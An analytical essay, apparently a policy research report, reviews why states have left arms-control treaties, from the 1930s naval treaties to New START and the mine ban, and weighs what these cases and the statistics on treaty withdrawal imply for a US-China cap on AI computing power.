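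In 1930 the powers met in London to extend the limits to cruisers, destroyers and submarines. They also agreed not to start replacement battleships until the end of 1936 (NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*). Japan again asked for 70% of American strength. It got equality in submarines, about 70% in destroyers and light cruisers, and 60% in heavy cruisers, the class its navy cared about most. But the Americans promised to build their last few heavy cruisers slowly, so that Japan would have about 70% of their strength in that class until the treaty expired. Across all these classes, Japan was allowed just under 70% of the American total.

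The Japanese navy had nearly got the tonnage it wanted, yet the treaty caused a political crisis in Tokyo. Katō Kanji, by then chief of the naval general staff, opposed it, but Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi's government approved it. Hamaguchi's opponents accused him of usurping the emperor's authority over the armed forces. A nationalist shot him that November, and he died the following year. In 1932 young naval officers murdered another prime minister. Over the next two years a new navy minister forced many of the admirals who had supported the treaties into retirement.

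### Japan's notice of December 1934

By 1934 Japan wanted to abolish the ratio rather than improve it, and proposed a "common upper limit" that would apply equally to the largest navies. Britain and the United States refused, arguing that they had to defend more than one ocean, so equal fleets would leave Japan dominant in the western Pacific.

Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934 that it would end the Washington Naval Treaty. Article XXIII, as printed by the National Library of New Zealand, kept the treaty in force until 31 December 1936 and required two years' notice to end it then. Finke puts Japan's notice at the end of a 24-year period, but the treaty was less than 13 years old. The notice ended the treaty for all five powers and required them to hold a conference within a year. In its reply, reproduced by the online library ibiblio, the United States defended limits set "on a proportionate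 basis" as voluntary and compatible with sovereignty, and noted that governments had two years to consider what to do next. Japan walked out of the next London conference in January 1936, and the limits lapsed at the end of that year.

Japan's demand for a common limit is the best evidence that prestige mattered. If its navy had cared only about defending home waters, it could have settled for 70%, which it had called sufficient for more than a decade. Many Japanese also associated the treaty ratio with other slights, above all the American law of 1924 that shut out Japanese immigrants. But the admirals who hated the treaties also wanted larger budgets, and talk of national honour helped them get the money.

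Military ambition is the other strong explanation for Japan's withdrawal. Japan had seized Manchuria in 1931 and expected American opposition to further expansion in China. In the autumn of 1934, before it gave notice, its navy began planning battleships far above the treaty's limit of 35,000 tons. The plans led to the *Yamato*, which displaced about 64,000 tons and carried 18-inch guns. Japanese planners thought the Americans would be slow to match such ships because ships of that size would be too wide for the Panama Canal. On this view, Japan left partly because it thought larger ships could offset its lower rank.

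In terms of tonnage, Japan's decision to leave was a mistake. In March 1934 Congress had authorised the US Navy to build up to its treaty limits after years of staying below them, so the limits on American building were about to become more useful to Japan. In 1940 Congress approved a naval expansion of about 70%, the kind of arms race Katō Tomosaburō had feared. Prestige, the purge of the admirals and overconfidence about the new battleships explain the decision better than a comparison of shipbuilding capacity does.

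*Enduring Arms Control Myths* (Dodge, 2026) uses the naval treaties as part of a broader case against American arms control. Dodge argues that hostile states arm to achieve political goals and ignore treaties that become inconvenient. Japan's invasion of Manchuria supports the first claim. The second fits Japan less well, because although some of its cruisers exceeded their permitted weight, it left the treaty openly and gave the full two years' notice.

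### Equal, proportional and catch-up caps

The same choices would arise in negotiations over computing power. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the leader has 10 million AI chips and the follower has 4 million.

| Type of cap | Leader's chips | Follower's chips | Ratio | Nearest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze at present stocks | 10 million | 4 million | 2.5 to 1 | Pacific bases, 1922 |
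| Proportional cut by half | 5 million | 2 million | 2.5 to 1 | Washington battleship ratio |
| Equal cap | 6 million | Up to 6 million | 1 to 1 | Japan's demand in 1934 |
| Catch-up | 10 million | Rising to 8 million | 1.25 to 1 | Heavy cruisers, 1930 |

If both states cut their chips by half, the ratio stays the same but the difference falls from 6 million chips to 3 million. If the leader could soon have 30 million chips, a fixed ratio protects the follower, as Katō Tomosaburō thought it protected Japan. But a follower that expects to catch up would rather wait than accept one, and a government can change its view of its prospects within a few years, as Japan's did.

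Under an equal cap, the leader would have to switch off 4 million chips while the follower could add more. Other differences between the countries would also remain. Gromyko's ban would have reduced both arsenals to zero but left the Soviet Union with the larger army and the United States with all the practical experience of making bombs. Similarly, an equal cap on chips would favour whichever country had better algorithms.

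The heavy-cruiser deal suggests a compromise in which the leader keeps a higher legal ceiling but promises not to use all of it for several years. Its politicians could then say that the country was still ahead while the follower narrowed the real gap. In 1930, however, Japanese nationalists attacked the 60% limit in the treaty and gave their government little credit for the 70% ratio it had secured in practice. A Chinese government that accepted a lower limit than the United States might face similar criticism, though it has more control over what its critics can publish.

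### Where the comparison fails

Battleships were easier to observe than AI development is, but Japan still managed to conceal some of its own. A battleship took several years to build, in view of anyone who could see the shipyard. AI chips can also be counted, but observers cannot tell from outside what a data centre is computing. Japan hid the *Yamato*'s sister ship behind rope screens, and American intelligence did not learn the true size of the guns until long after the ships were in service.

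The faster pace of AI is a bigger difference. The *Yamato* took about four years to go from keel-laying to service, so two years' notice gave rivals a useful warning. In AI, two years is more than three times the average American lead. A technical review after eight years, as in the Washington treaty, would come far too late for a compute cap.

Zaidi and Dafoe add that private companies develop most AI, while governments controlled early atomic technology. AI is also already widely useful in the economy, while the commercial value of early atomic technology was uncertain. They also note that a country gains little from more nuclear weapons once it can reliably retaliate, but that nobody has found a similar plateau for AI. Being permanently second could therefore be worse in AI than in nuclear weapons, which gives a country that is behind more reason to resist an agreement that would keep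 it there.

The United States proposed a limit when it led in atomic weapons in 1946, but as the leader in AI in 2026 it has refused to consider one. Bush and his colleague James Conant, who were among the Americans behind the atomic plan, had warned in 1944 that their country's advantage would last no more than three or four years, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. They also warned that only an international agreement could provide security after that. The American lead in AI is much shorter, but Trump treats it as a reason to keep racing.

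## Treaties left because of cheating, outsiders or new technology

The Soviet Union and Japan objected to the rank an agreement would give them. Governments that have left arms treaties since the 1990s have mostly given other reasons, such as a new threat, a partner's cheating, a war or a rival that never joined. These reasons were usually real, but most had existed for years before the state left, so something else must explain the timing.

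### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 2002

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 banned the United States and the Soviet Union from building nationwide defences against long-range missiles. From 1974 each country could have one site with up to 100 interceptors. Both had reason to accept these limits, because a country with nationwide defences might feel safer striking first, and its rival would probably build more missiles to get through them.

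President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001 that the United States would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in six months. He relied on a clause that lets a party leave if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. Bush said that the Soviet Union no longer existed and that the treaty stopped his government from defending Americans against terrorists and "rogue states".

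The threat was real but developed slowly. In 1998 a commission under Donald Rumsfeld warned that a hostile state could build a missile able to reach the United States within about five years of deciding to. A few weeks later North Korea fired a three-stage rocket over Japan, but it did not successfully test a missile with the range to reach the United States until 2017.

The obstacle was the treaty's ban on defending the whole country, not its limit on the number of interceptors. The United States had five interceptors in Alaska by the end of 2004 and 44 at two sites by 2017, fewer than half of what the treaty allowed. President Clinton had asked Russia to amend the treaty, and Russia had refused. Bush also wanted to develop defences on ships and aircraft, which a small amendment would not have permitted.

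Russian weakness probably mattered at least as much as North Korean rockets. James Goldgeier and Michael McFaul, two American specialists on Russia, wrote in 2003 that Bush could threaten to leave the treaty because Russia was too weak to respond. By 2001 the United States no longer had an equal whose restraint it needed in exchange for its own. Republicans in Congress had also been pressing for a national missile defence since the 1990s.

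The immediate consequences were mild. In May 2002, three weeks before the exit took effect, the United States and Russia signed the Moscow Treaty, agreeing to cut their deployed strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 each. Dodge cites this as evidence that missile defences do not drive a rival to build more weapons. But the Moscow Treaty had no verification, and the day after the ABM Treaty ended, Russia abandoned START II, which would have required deeper cuts than those then in force. In 2018 Putin presented several new nuclear weapons as his answer to the American exit. Russia was poor in 2002, and its reaction then was a bad guide to what it would do once it had more money.

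### The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, 2019

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned US and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles, more than two-thirds of them Soviet.

In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a prohibited cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729. In November 2018 Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, said Russia had developed this long-range mobile missile by combining two kinds of test that each looked lawful. The treaty let a country test a missile at any range from a fixed launcher on land if the missile was meant to be launched from ships or aircraft. According to Coats, Russia fired the 9M729 well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher and then shorter distances from a mobile one.

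Russia said the 9M729 missile could fly only 480 kilometres. It also accused the United States of violating the treaty, saying that launchers at an American missile-defence base in Romania could also fire cruise missiles. NATO governments sided with the United States, and later evidence supports them. Ukraine said in October 2025 that Russia had been firing the 9M729 at Ukrainian territory, and Reuters reported one flight of more than 1,200 kilometres.

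But Russian cheating does not explain why the United States left in 2019, because the Obama administration had made the same accusation in 2014 and stayed in, hoping to bring Russia back into compliance. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union built a large radar near Krasnoyarsk that the ABM Treaty prohibited. President Reagan kept that treaty and went on negotiating, and the Soviets eventually admitted the breach and took the radar down.

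China had become a bigger concern by 2019. John Bolton, later Trump's national security adviser, argued in 2014 that the INF Treaty restricted the United States in East Asia but not China. Admiral Harry Harris, the commander of American forces in the Pacific, told Congress in 2017 that about 95% of China's missile force would violate the treaty if China belonged to it. In October 2018 Trump complained that the treaty did not include China. The day after it ended in August 2019, his defence secretary, Mark Esper, said he wanted to place intermediate-range missiles in Asia. Sixteen days after it ended, the United States tested one, from the same type of launcher that Russia had complained about in Romania.

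The United States evidently left for both reasons. Russia's breach gave it a justification its allies would accept, and China's missiles gave it a military reason to leave. Its withdrawal did not lead China to accept any limits. Russia said it would not deploy such missiles unless the United States did, but it dropped that promise in August 2025, after the United States had sent a launcher for them to the Philippines.

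### Russia's suspension of New START, 2023

New START, which Presidents Obama and Medvedev signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. The two countries inspected each other's bases and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications about their weapons over the treaty's lifetime, according to NPR's *For the first time in decades, the U.S. and Russia have no limits* (2026).

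Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START on 21 February 2023, a year after he invaded Ukraine. Interfax's *Russia suspends participation in New START, not withdrawing from it* quotes him as saying that the West wanted to inflict a "strategic defeat" on Russia and was meddling with its nuclear facilities. According to Meduza's live coverage of the same speech, *Mr Putin, the mic is yours* (2023), he called it nonsense to admit American inspectors while Washington was helping Ukraine attack Russian aviation. Ukrainian drones had hit a Russian nuclear bomber base in December 2022.

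His conditions for returning support the same conclusion. He wanted the United States to stop supporting Ukraine, and Britain and France to join arms talks, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*. Neither demand concerned how the treaty was working. The Russian Foreign Ministry gave a more legal account in its *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia Concerning the Expiration* (2026), arguing that American hostility had fundamentally changed the security situation and that American conduct under the treaty was a material breach. These arguments are close to the grounds for leaving a treaty in Articles 62 and 60 of the Vienna Convention. The only breach the ministry describes at any length is American work on missile defence, which Russia had complained about long before 2023.

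There is little evidence for another possible motive, hiding a build-up. In the last exchange of data, in September 2022, Russia declared 1,549 warheads, one below the limit. Without inspectors in Russia, American officials could not confirm that it had complied throughout 2022, but they thought it was probably under the limit at the end of the year, the Arms Control Association reported. In January 2025 the State Department had "high confidence" that Russia had not gone far above the limits in 2024, though it might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for part of the year, as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces Under New START*. If Russia had suspended the treaty to expand its arsenal, it would probably have expanded it more than that.

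The two countries had continued arms control during serious disputes. In 1972 they concluded their first agreements on strategic weapons while the United States was bombing North Vietnam, a Soviet ally. New START inspections continued after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. The difference in 2023 was that the United States was supplying weapons for use against Russia's own forces, in a war that was going badly for Russia.

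### After New START expired

In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's numerical limits for a year after the treaty expired in February 2026, if the United States did the same. Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but his government never formally replied. On the day the treaty expired, Trump called it badly negotiated and "grossly violated", and said he wanted a better one. The charge of violation fits the halted inspections much better than the number of warheads.

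*New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports two other American complaints from a speech by Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control. The treaty did not cover Russia's large stock of shorter-range nuclear weapons, and it did not limit China's growing arsenal. China refuses to negotiate limits until the United States and Russia, which have far more warheads, make cuts. It is objecting to limits that would keep it behind, and it is much further behind in nuclear weapons than in AI. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American group that works to reduce nuclear dangers, notes that China has never been party to an agreement limiting strategic nuclear arms.

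Trump had said in January that he would make a deal with Russia without China, so China's absence need not have stopped him from accepting Putin's offer. He seems to have preferred having no limits to keeping the old ones while he looked for something better.

The American and Russian arsenals have had no legal limit since 5 February 2026, but Russia has said that it still observes the old limits voluntarily. Its foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament on 11 February that Russia would do so only as long as the United States did. In August the Russian newspaper *Kommersant* described that position as unchanged and stated that the two governments had agreed in February to observe the limits for at least six months. That agreement is doubtful, because Liang found only that negotiators had reportedly discussed such an understanding, which the Kremlin confirmed and American officials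 did not. The State Department's Christopher Yeaw said he knew of no "gentlemen's agreement" when asked about one, according to *State Department Official*, a report on Antiwar.com.

Neither country sends the other data or admits inspectors, so it is hard to say whether either has kept to the limits. Both have a practical reason for caution. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START, warned the Senate that if the United States started adding warheads to its missiles, Russia could add them faster.

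Trump, Xi and Putin discussed nuclear weapons in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, at the first meeting of the three countries' leaders. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no limits, according to Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Trump said that morning that when he asked China to stop building nuclear weapons, it asked him to give up 2,000 of his. In his statement, Xi did not repeat China's usual demand that the United States and Russia cut their arsenals first, which might be a small opening. Putin said the summit declaration set no ambitious goals and would not force anyone to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Daryl Kimball points out in an Arms Control Association editorial, *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear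 Disarmament?* (2026), that these three countries, Britain and France have held a formal nuclear dialogue since 2010 without tangible results on arms control.

### The mine ban, 2025

The 1997 Ottawa Convention bans its members from using, making or stockpiling anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or near them. More than 160 states had joined by 2025, but Russia, the United States and China never did.

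In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states jointly recommended leaving the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines. They said that the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had increased significantly and that their armed forces needed more freedom to choose weapons. Finland announced in April that it also planned to leave.

| State | Notice given | Exit took effect | Stated reason |
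|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Increased threat from Russia and Belarus |
| Latvia | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Increased threat from Russia and Belarus |
| Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Increased threat from Russia and Belarus |
| Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 | Wider choice of defences against Russia as a long-term danger |
| Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 | Increased threat from Russia and Belarus |

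In July 2025 Ukraine, which Russia had mined heavily, declared that it was suspending the convention instead of withdrawing. It did so because a state that is at war when its six months' notice of withdrawal runs out must stay in until the war ends. The convention has no article allowing suspension, and some other members objected.

Russia's absence alone cannot explain these exits, because all five states joined knowing that Russia was outside. Finland, which has the longest border with Russia of any EU member, joined as late as 2012. The five came to see a Russian invasion as more likely after Russia attacked Ukraine in 2022, and mines began to look useful to them after Russia used mines to slow the Ukrainian counter-offensive of 2023.

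The exits also had a political purpose. Estonia said in March 2025 that it had no plans to acquire anti-personnel mines, so leaving was at first mainly a signal that it would use any means to defend itself. Norway faced the same outsider, Russia, on its border but stayed, arguing that leaving would weaken the stigma against mines everywhere. It had less to lose by staying, because its border with Russia is short and far to the north.

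### North Korea and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections of their nuclear plants. North Korea joined in 1985 but did not admit inspectors until 1992. The inspectors soon concluded that North Korea had probably separated more plutonium, which can be used in bombs, than it had declared, and they asked to see two waste sites.

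North Korea refused, and announced on 12 March 1993 that it was leaving. It blamed American military exercises with South Korea and said the inspectors were biased. The treaty required three months' notice, and North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before the notice ran out, after talks with the United States. Under a 1994 agreement, it froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors that were harder to use for weapons.

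The agreement broke down in late 2002, when American officials accused North Korea of secretly trying to enrich uranium, another route to a bomb, and stopped the oil shipments. North Korea expelled the inspectors and announced on 10 January 2003 that it would leave the treaty the next day. It argued that it had already served all but one day of the notice it gave in 1993. It cited American hostility as a reason for leaving, including Bush's description of it as part of an "axis of evil". It tested its first nuclear bomb in October 2006.

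The other members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty never settled whether North Korea's exit was valid. The U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) still lists North Korea among the countries it reviews under the treaty.

The simplest explanation for North Korea's departure is that it wanted the weapon the treaty prohibited. It began looking for a second route to a bomb during the eight-year freeze on its plutonium, and it has kept its weapons through every later offer. Its fear of an American attack may well have been sincere, but that would also have been a reason to want a bomb. Many people think that North Korea mainly wanted aid and security, and that it used the bomb programme to bargain for them. The freeze supports this view, and the United States was late in delivering what it had promised.

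### Whether arms control works only when states hardly need it

The British-American strategist Colin Gray argued in *House of Cards* (1992) that arms control must fail between states hostile enough to need it, because the same hostility prevents them from agreeing. Dodge quotes his view that arms control is either impossible or unimportant.

Her own study for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank that favours stronger nuclear forces, adds an explanation based on domestic politics. A democratic leader who has celebrated a treaty is reluctant to tell voters that the other side is breaking it, so authoritarian states can cheat for years with few consequences. She recommends that every American negotiation have a "red team" to look for wishful thinking, and that Congress ask in advance what the government will do about each likely violation. She thinks that without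 such changes the United States would be better off with no arms control.

The INF case fits Dodge's account of cheating fairly well, but her claim that adversaries did not reciprocate American nuclear reductions is weaker. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that he would withdraw thousands of short-range nuclear weapons without a treaty. Gorbachev responded within weeks with similar steps, and Boris Yeltsin went further in 1992. The two countries took an estimated 17,000 such weapons out of service. Dodge could answer that nobody verified the Russian reductions, and Gray could answer that the Cold War was ending anyway.

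A few treaties between hostile states have lasted. In 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, and none of them has resumed. Gray could call the test ban unimportant, since the testing moved underground. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty is probably part of the reason, along with American security guarantees to allies.

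New START is harder for Gray to explain. Gottemoeller told NPR that deployed warheads fell under a series of treaties from about 12,000 on each side at the height of the Cold War to 1,550. Much of that happened while relations were good, as Gray would expect. But Russia stayed close to the limit for at least two years after suspending the treaty, while the United States was arming Ukraine. The Russian Foreign Ministry conceded in 2026 that the treaty had helped to discourage an arms race. The limits may have survived partly because Russia could not easily afford to exceed them, but they could still be useful, since the United States could plan its forces without assuming the worst.

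Gray's rule is also difficult to test because almost any outcome fits it. A treaty that collapses counts as impossible, and one that survives counts as unimportant. A more modest claim is better supported, that hostile states can keep a limit when both prefer it to an open race, but tend to drop it when one of them finds a way to do better without it.

### Which motives would apply to an AI limit

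Of these motives, new technology is the most likely to lead the United States or China to leave an agreement between them. Missile defence took decades to go from the first designs to five interceptors in Alaska, whereas AI training methods improve every few months. The ABM case also suggests that the side that leaves would be the one that thinks its rival cannot respond. That could be the United States if it pulled several years ahead, or China if it learned to train leading models on far fewer chips.

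Suspicion of cheating would also threaten an AI agreement, and would probably end it sooner. The United States left the INF Treaty five years after accusing Russia of violating it with the 9M729 missile. It could wait that long because a few dozen extra cruise missiles did not change the nuclear balance. Five years is more than eight times the average American lead in AI, so neither government could be that patient, and each might leave on much weaker evidence. Russia produced a prohibited missile by combining two permitted kinds of test, and a developer might similarly try to build a prohibited model from several training runs that each stayed under the cap.

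Taiwan is the obvious candidate for a wider political conflict that could end an agreement. China has already broken off arms talks over American arms sales to the island, declining to follow up a November 2023 meeting on nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association. A suspension would also weaken a cap on AI training more than it weakened New START. After Russia shut out the inspectors, American satellites could still count its missile silos and submarines, and the State Department remained fairly sure that no large breach had occurred. Satellites could not check a cap on training in the same way.

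Fear of an outsider would matter least at first. China was the outsider to the INF Treaty and Russia to the mine ban, and each was a main rival of the states that left. If the United States and China both joined an AI limit, no other country would be close behind them. The danger would grow if the limit lasted long enough for others to catch up, or if companies moved their chips to countries outside it. States can also use an outsider as an excuse for refusing to join. Washington wanted China in the next nuclear treaty and Moscow wanted Britain and France, although the United States and Russia hold most of the world's nuclear weapons and could have limited them without anyone else.

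North Korea's motive applies less directly to AI, because the United States and China already have the most advanced systems and would be limiting how much further they went. It could still arise if either government decided that superintelligence was worth breaking the agreement for. The case also shows that a country can reverse a freeze quickly if it keeps its equipment and materials. North Korea kept its reactor and about 8,000 used fuel rods during an eight-year production freeze, and within months of expelling the inspectors it was extracting plutonium from the rods. A country that had only switched off its AI chips under a cap could restart even faster.

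## What statistics on treaty withdrawal show

Arms treaties that collapsed are well known because they were important, so they are a poor guide to how often states leave treaties in general or what consequences they face for leaving. Researchers have tried to answer those questions by counting withdrawals across thousands of agreements.

### How often states leave

States left multilateral treaties 1,547 times between 1945 and 2004 and ratified them 32,021 times, according to *Exiting Treaties* (Helfer, 2005). From 1975 onwards, a state left a treaty about every ten days, far more often than most international lawyers had assumed. But the exits were concentrated in a few treaties. Of the 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded after 1945, only 191, or 3.5%, had lost a member through withdrawal. The figure was 14% for treaties from the first five years after the war, perhaps because they had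 become outdated or because states had had longer to leave them.

Many of these exits were administrative. When a state ratifies the new version of some labour conventions, for example, it automatically leaves the old one. In *Damaged Relations* (2023), Schmidt counted only cases in which one state left while others remained bound. There were 572 of these between 1945 and 2010, equal to less than 1% of the 74,255 ratifications. In 222 of them, the state was the first to leave the treaty. Only nine of those first exits were from security treaties, although the data included 244 such treaties.

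*Principled and Pragmatic Exit*, a 2022 dissertation by Bang-Jensen, has the widest count of treaty withdrawals, with more than 4,800 between 1919 and 2019. It found that states leave security treaties less often than economic, labour or environmental ones. Canada, Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan were among the states that withdrew most often, even as a share of the treaties they had joined. These countries are among the most committed to international cooperation, so a long record of withdrawals does not show that a government is hostile to it.

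These low rates don't show that an AI limit would probably last. Helfer points out that states tend to join only the treaties they intend to keep, and that many treaties require so little that no state has a reason to leave. States that refuse to join aren't counted as exits, so the exit rate would stay the same even if every government rejected a compute cap. Helfer and Schmidt also both exclude two-party treaties, such as the ABM Treaty, although these are the closest parallel to a cap agreed between the United States and China. Helfer notes that the UN records many more exits from two-party treaties than from multilateral ones.

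### Why treaties let states leave

Helfer compares an exit clause to an insurance policy. A government that doesn't know whether a treaty will suit it in ten years is more willing to sign if it can leave, and may accept stricter obligations. But its partners have less reason to invest in a treaty that it might abandon, especially if the treaty caps compute, because they could not recover the time they lost under the cap.

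Withdrawal clauses also let governments bargain by threatening to leave. The United States once gave notice that it was leaving the Warsaw Convention, which governs airlines' liability to passengers, and took the notice back after it got the changes it wanted. Databases of exits omit threats like this one, so they understate how much governments use the right to leave.

According to Helfer, a state might leave a treaty openly rather than stay and cheat because a lawful exit protects it from the treaty's penalties and shows some respect for the rules. But a state hoping to surprise its rival would still prefer to cheat.

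### What predicts an exit

The best evidence on why states withdraw comes from international organisations rather than treaties. Data on 493 organisations and about 200 withdrawals since 1945 let researchers compare the states that left with those that stayed. States were more likely to leave when their preferences had diverged from those of other members, and when other states had already left. Levels of democracy in the country and in the organisation also mattered, but less.

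Research is divided on whether nationalism leads states to leave agreements. Many commentators blamed it for Brexit and for President Trump's withdrawals, and later research found it important, but earlier work did not find it to be a main cause of past exits. Either way, there is little reassurance in the record about an AI limit, because the United States and China already have diverging preferences.

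The content of the agreement also seems to matter. Bang-Jensen trained software to classify treaty texts and found that states were more likely to leave treaties with precise obligations or with powers delegated to an outside body. Provisions for resolving disputes may have made exit less likely. Separate work on international organisations also links delegated authority to exit, especially by democracies. A verifiable compute cap would need precise thresholds and inspectors with real powers. But states may stay in vague treaties mainly because those treaties don't stop them from doing anything, so these findings are not a good argument for a vague cap.

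Bang-Jensen also distinguishes two motives for leaving. In a principled exit, a state rejects what the treaty stands for, whether or not anyone would enforce it. Countries with strong women's rights, for example, were more likely to leave early labour conventions that restricted women's work in the name of protecting them. In a pragmatic exit, a state leaves to avoid consequences for breaking the rules, now or later. Burundi's departure from the International Criminal Court is the dissertation's main example.

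Leaving an AI limit out of objection to "globalist regulation" would be a principled exit, and leaving because inspectors were about to expose secret training would be a pragmatic one. The motive that worries negotiators most, the hope of overtaking a rival, does not fit either category well, because a state could approve of the cap, obey it fully and still leave once it had found a way to get ahead.

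Many departures from international organisations are also temporary. In *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026) counted 488 exits since 1914 and described states as often leaving strategically, to press for changes. The organisations usually survive. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) found that losing a founding member can hasten an organisation's end, but that losing an economically powerful state seems to help it survive, often because the organisation reforms or the state comes back.

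The Soviet Union and its allies left the World Health Organization for a few years around 1950 and later returned to much the same body. An AI limit would probably be harder to restore after a withdrawal. If the United States or China left a compute cap for two years, it could return with far more capable AI, and the other side would have little reason to accept the old terms.

### Partisanship and reciprocity in American decisions

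One study compares 24 American decisions between 1963 and 2021 to join, reject or leave arms control treaties. It uses qualitative comparative analysis, which records whether each of a few conditions was present in each case, then looks for combinations that consistently occur with the same outcome.

The conditions were a Republican president, a strong conservative bloc in the Senate, a lack of reciprocity and a date after the Cold War. A treaty lacked reciprocity if it set terms that favoured a rival, left out a major power, or if both American parties agreed that another member was breaking it. The United States rejected or left a treaty in nine of the 24 cases, and two combinations account for eight of them:

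| Combination | Treaties rejected or left |
|---|---|
| Democratic president and a treaty that lacked reciprocity | SALT II, the mine ban, the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty |
| Republican president and a strong conservative bloc in the Senate | INF, Open Skies, the Arms Trade Treaty, and the bans on cluster munitions and nuclear weapons |

Only Republican presidents withdrew from treaties already in force. But Republicans also concluded several major agreements during the Cold War, when conservative opposition in the Senate was weaker. Democratic presidents could not ratify a treaty without Republican support, because ratification needs the votes of two-thirds of the Senate. This suggests that a treaty limiting AI that a Democrat negotiated would have to look fair to Republican senators, and that a later Republican president might still withdraw from it.

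Whether a limit seems fair may depend on which country is ahead. In 1972 the first SALT agreement set lower limits for the United States than for the Soviet Union on some nuclear forces. Congress then demanded that no future agreement set lower limits for the United States. A cap that let China narrow the US lead in chips might provoke the same complaint, even if the United States stayed ahead.

With so few cases, judging one or two of them differently could change the result. Six of the 16 possible combinations of conditions never occurred, and the method could not explain the American exit from the ABM Treaty, which had the same conditions as two agreements that the United States joined. The method also leaves out decisions to stay. President Obama kept the United States in the INF Treaty after accusing Russia of violating it, so a Democratic president and a lack of reciprocity were not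 always enough to end American participation.

The legal form of an agreement may also affect how long it lasts. American presidents can make executive agreements without the two-thirds Senate vote a treaty requires, but Nyarko's *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* found that agreements concluded as treaties lasted longer. Nyarko attributes this to the political effort needed to win the Senate's consent, which makes a treaty a sign of stronger commitment. An executive agreement on AI would be easier to make, but Beijing would have more reason to doubt that the next president would keep it.

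### Design features of long-lived agreements

In a master's thesis, *The Institutional Design of Arms Control*, Budlong (2021) applied qualitative comparative analysis to 29 arms agreements that had entered into force, counting those that lasted more than 24 years as long-lived. Long life was associated with having at least one nuclear-armed member and no provision for transferring technology. It was also associated with having a body to settle disputes or, more surprisingly, no verification system.

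This evidence is too weak to justify leaving inspectors out of an AI agreement. The agreements without verification included voluntary groups that coordinate export controls, and such groups are much easier to maintain than a limit on a rival's weapons. Most of the agreements with verification were between Washington and Moscow, which wanted inspections because they distrusted each other. Budlong suggests that there may be an ideal level of verification, between too little to give confidence and so much that it causes disputes. But Budlong recorded verification only as present or absent, so the thesis could not test that idea.

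The 24-year threshold also classed several agreements as short-lived only because they were too recent to have lasted longer, and classed the ABM and INF treaties as long-lived although the United States abandoned both. Only two of the 29 agreements transferred technology, which is too few to support any conclusion about technology transfer. Long life is also a poor measure of success for a compute cap, which could remain in force for decades even if better algorithms made it useless.

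### What leaving costs

Other governments might be less willing to make agreements with a state that has left a treaty. This effect is hard to measure because relations may have worsened before the state left, in which case the exit would be a result of poor relations rather than their cause.

Schmidt dealt with this by comparing two groups of states, those that belonged to the abandoned treaty and those that did not. The measure was how many treaties each state ratified in a year that the leaver had already ratified. In 1975, for example, Canada ratified four treaties that the United States had already ratified, so Canada's score towards the United States that year was four. The effect of an exit is the change among fellow members minus the change among non-members:

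effect = (members after − members before) − (non-members after − non-members before)

Suppose the average number of such treaties falls from 1.5 to 0.5 among fellow members and from 1 to 0.5 among non-members. The members' average fell by 1 and the non-members' by 0.5, so the estimated effect of the exit is the difference, a fall of 0.5.

Schmidt matched each fellow member with non-members that had similar trade with the leaver, levels of power and democracy, and records of joining the leaver's treaties over the previous four years. Using the 222 first exits, Schmidt found that fellow members ratified 7.9% fewer treaties with the leaver over seven years, counting the year of the exit. For a typical treaty with 25 members, that means 339 ratifications instead of 368. The drop was 5.3% after one year and reached 9.8% after four.

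Schmidt also ran the analysis as if each exit had happened two years earlier, and found no significant drop before the real exit. This makes it less likely that relations already worsening before the exit explain the result, although a quarrel that began at the same time as the exit still could.

Schmidt reports no significant change in non-members' behaviour. If the damage came from a general reputation for unreliability, non-members should have reacted too, because treaty exits are public. Schmidt argues that fellow members react because they experience the broken promise directly. They also bear the material costs and have to defend the treaty in public, which draws them further into the dispute.

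When France withdrew in 1966 from a NATO agreement on the status of allied forces, members of the agreement reacted differently from the Soviet Union, which was outside it. President Johnson told his officials to avoid recriminations, but his secretary of state, Dean Rusk, asked President de Gaulle whether the order for American troops to leave included the dead in military cemeteries. American and West German officials then pushed for tougher terms to punish France. The Soviet Union saw an opportunity, and its ambassador said it would gladly sign an alliance or non-aggression treaty with France. NATO members joined fewer treaties with France for several years, but the number had returned to its earlier level by 1972.

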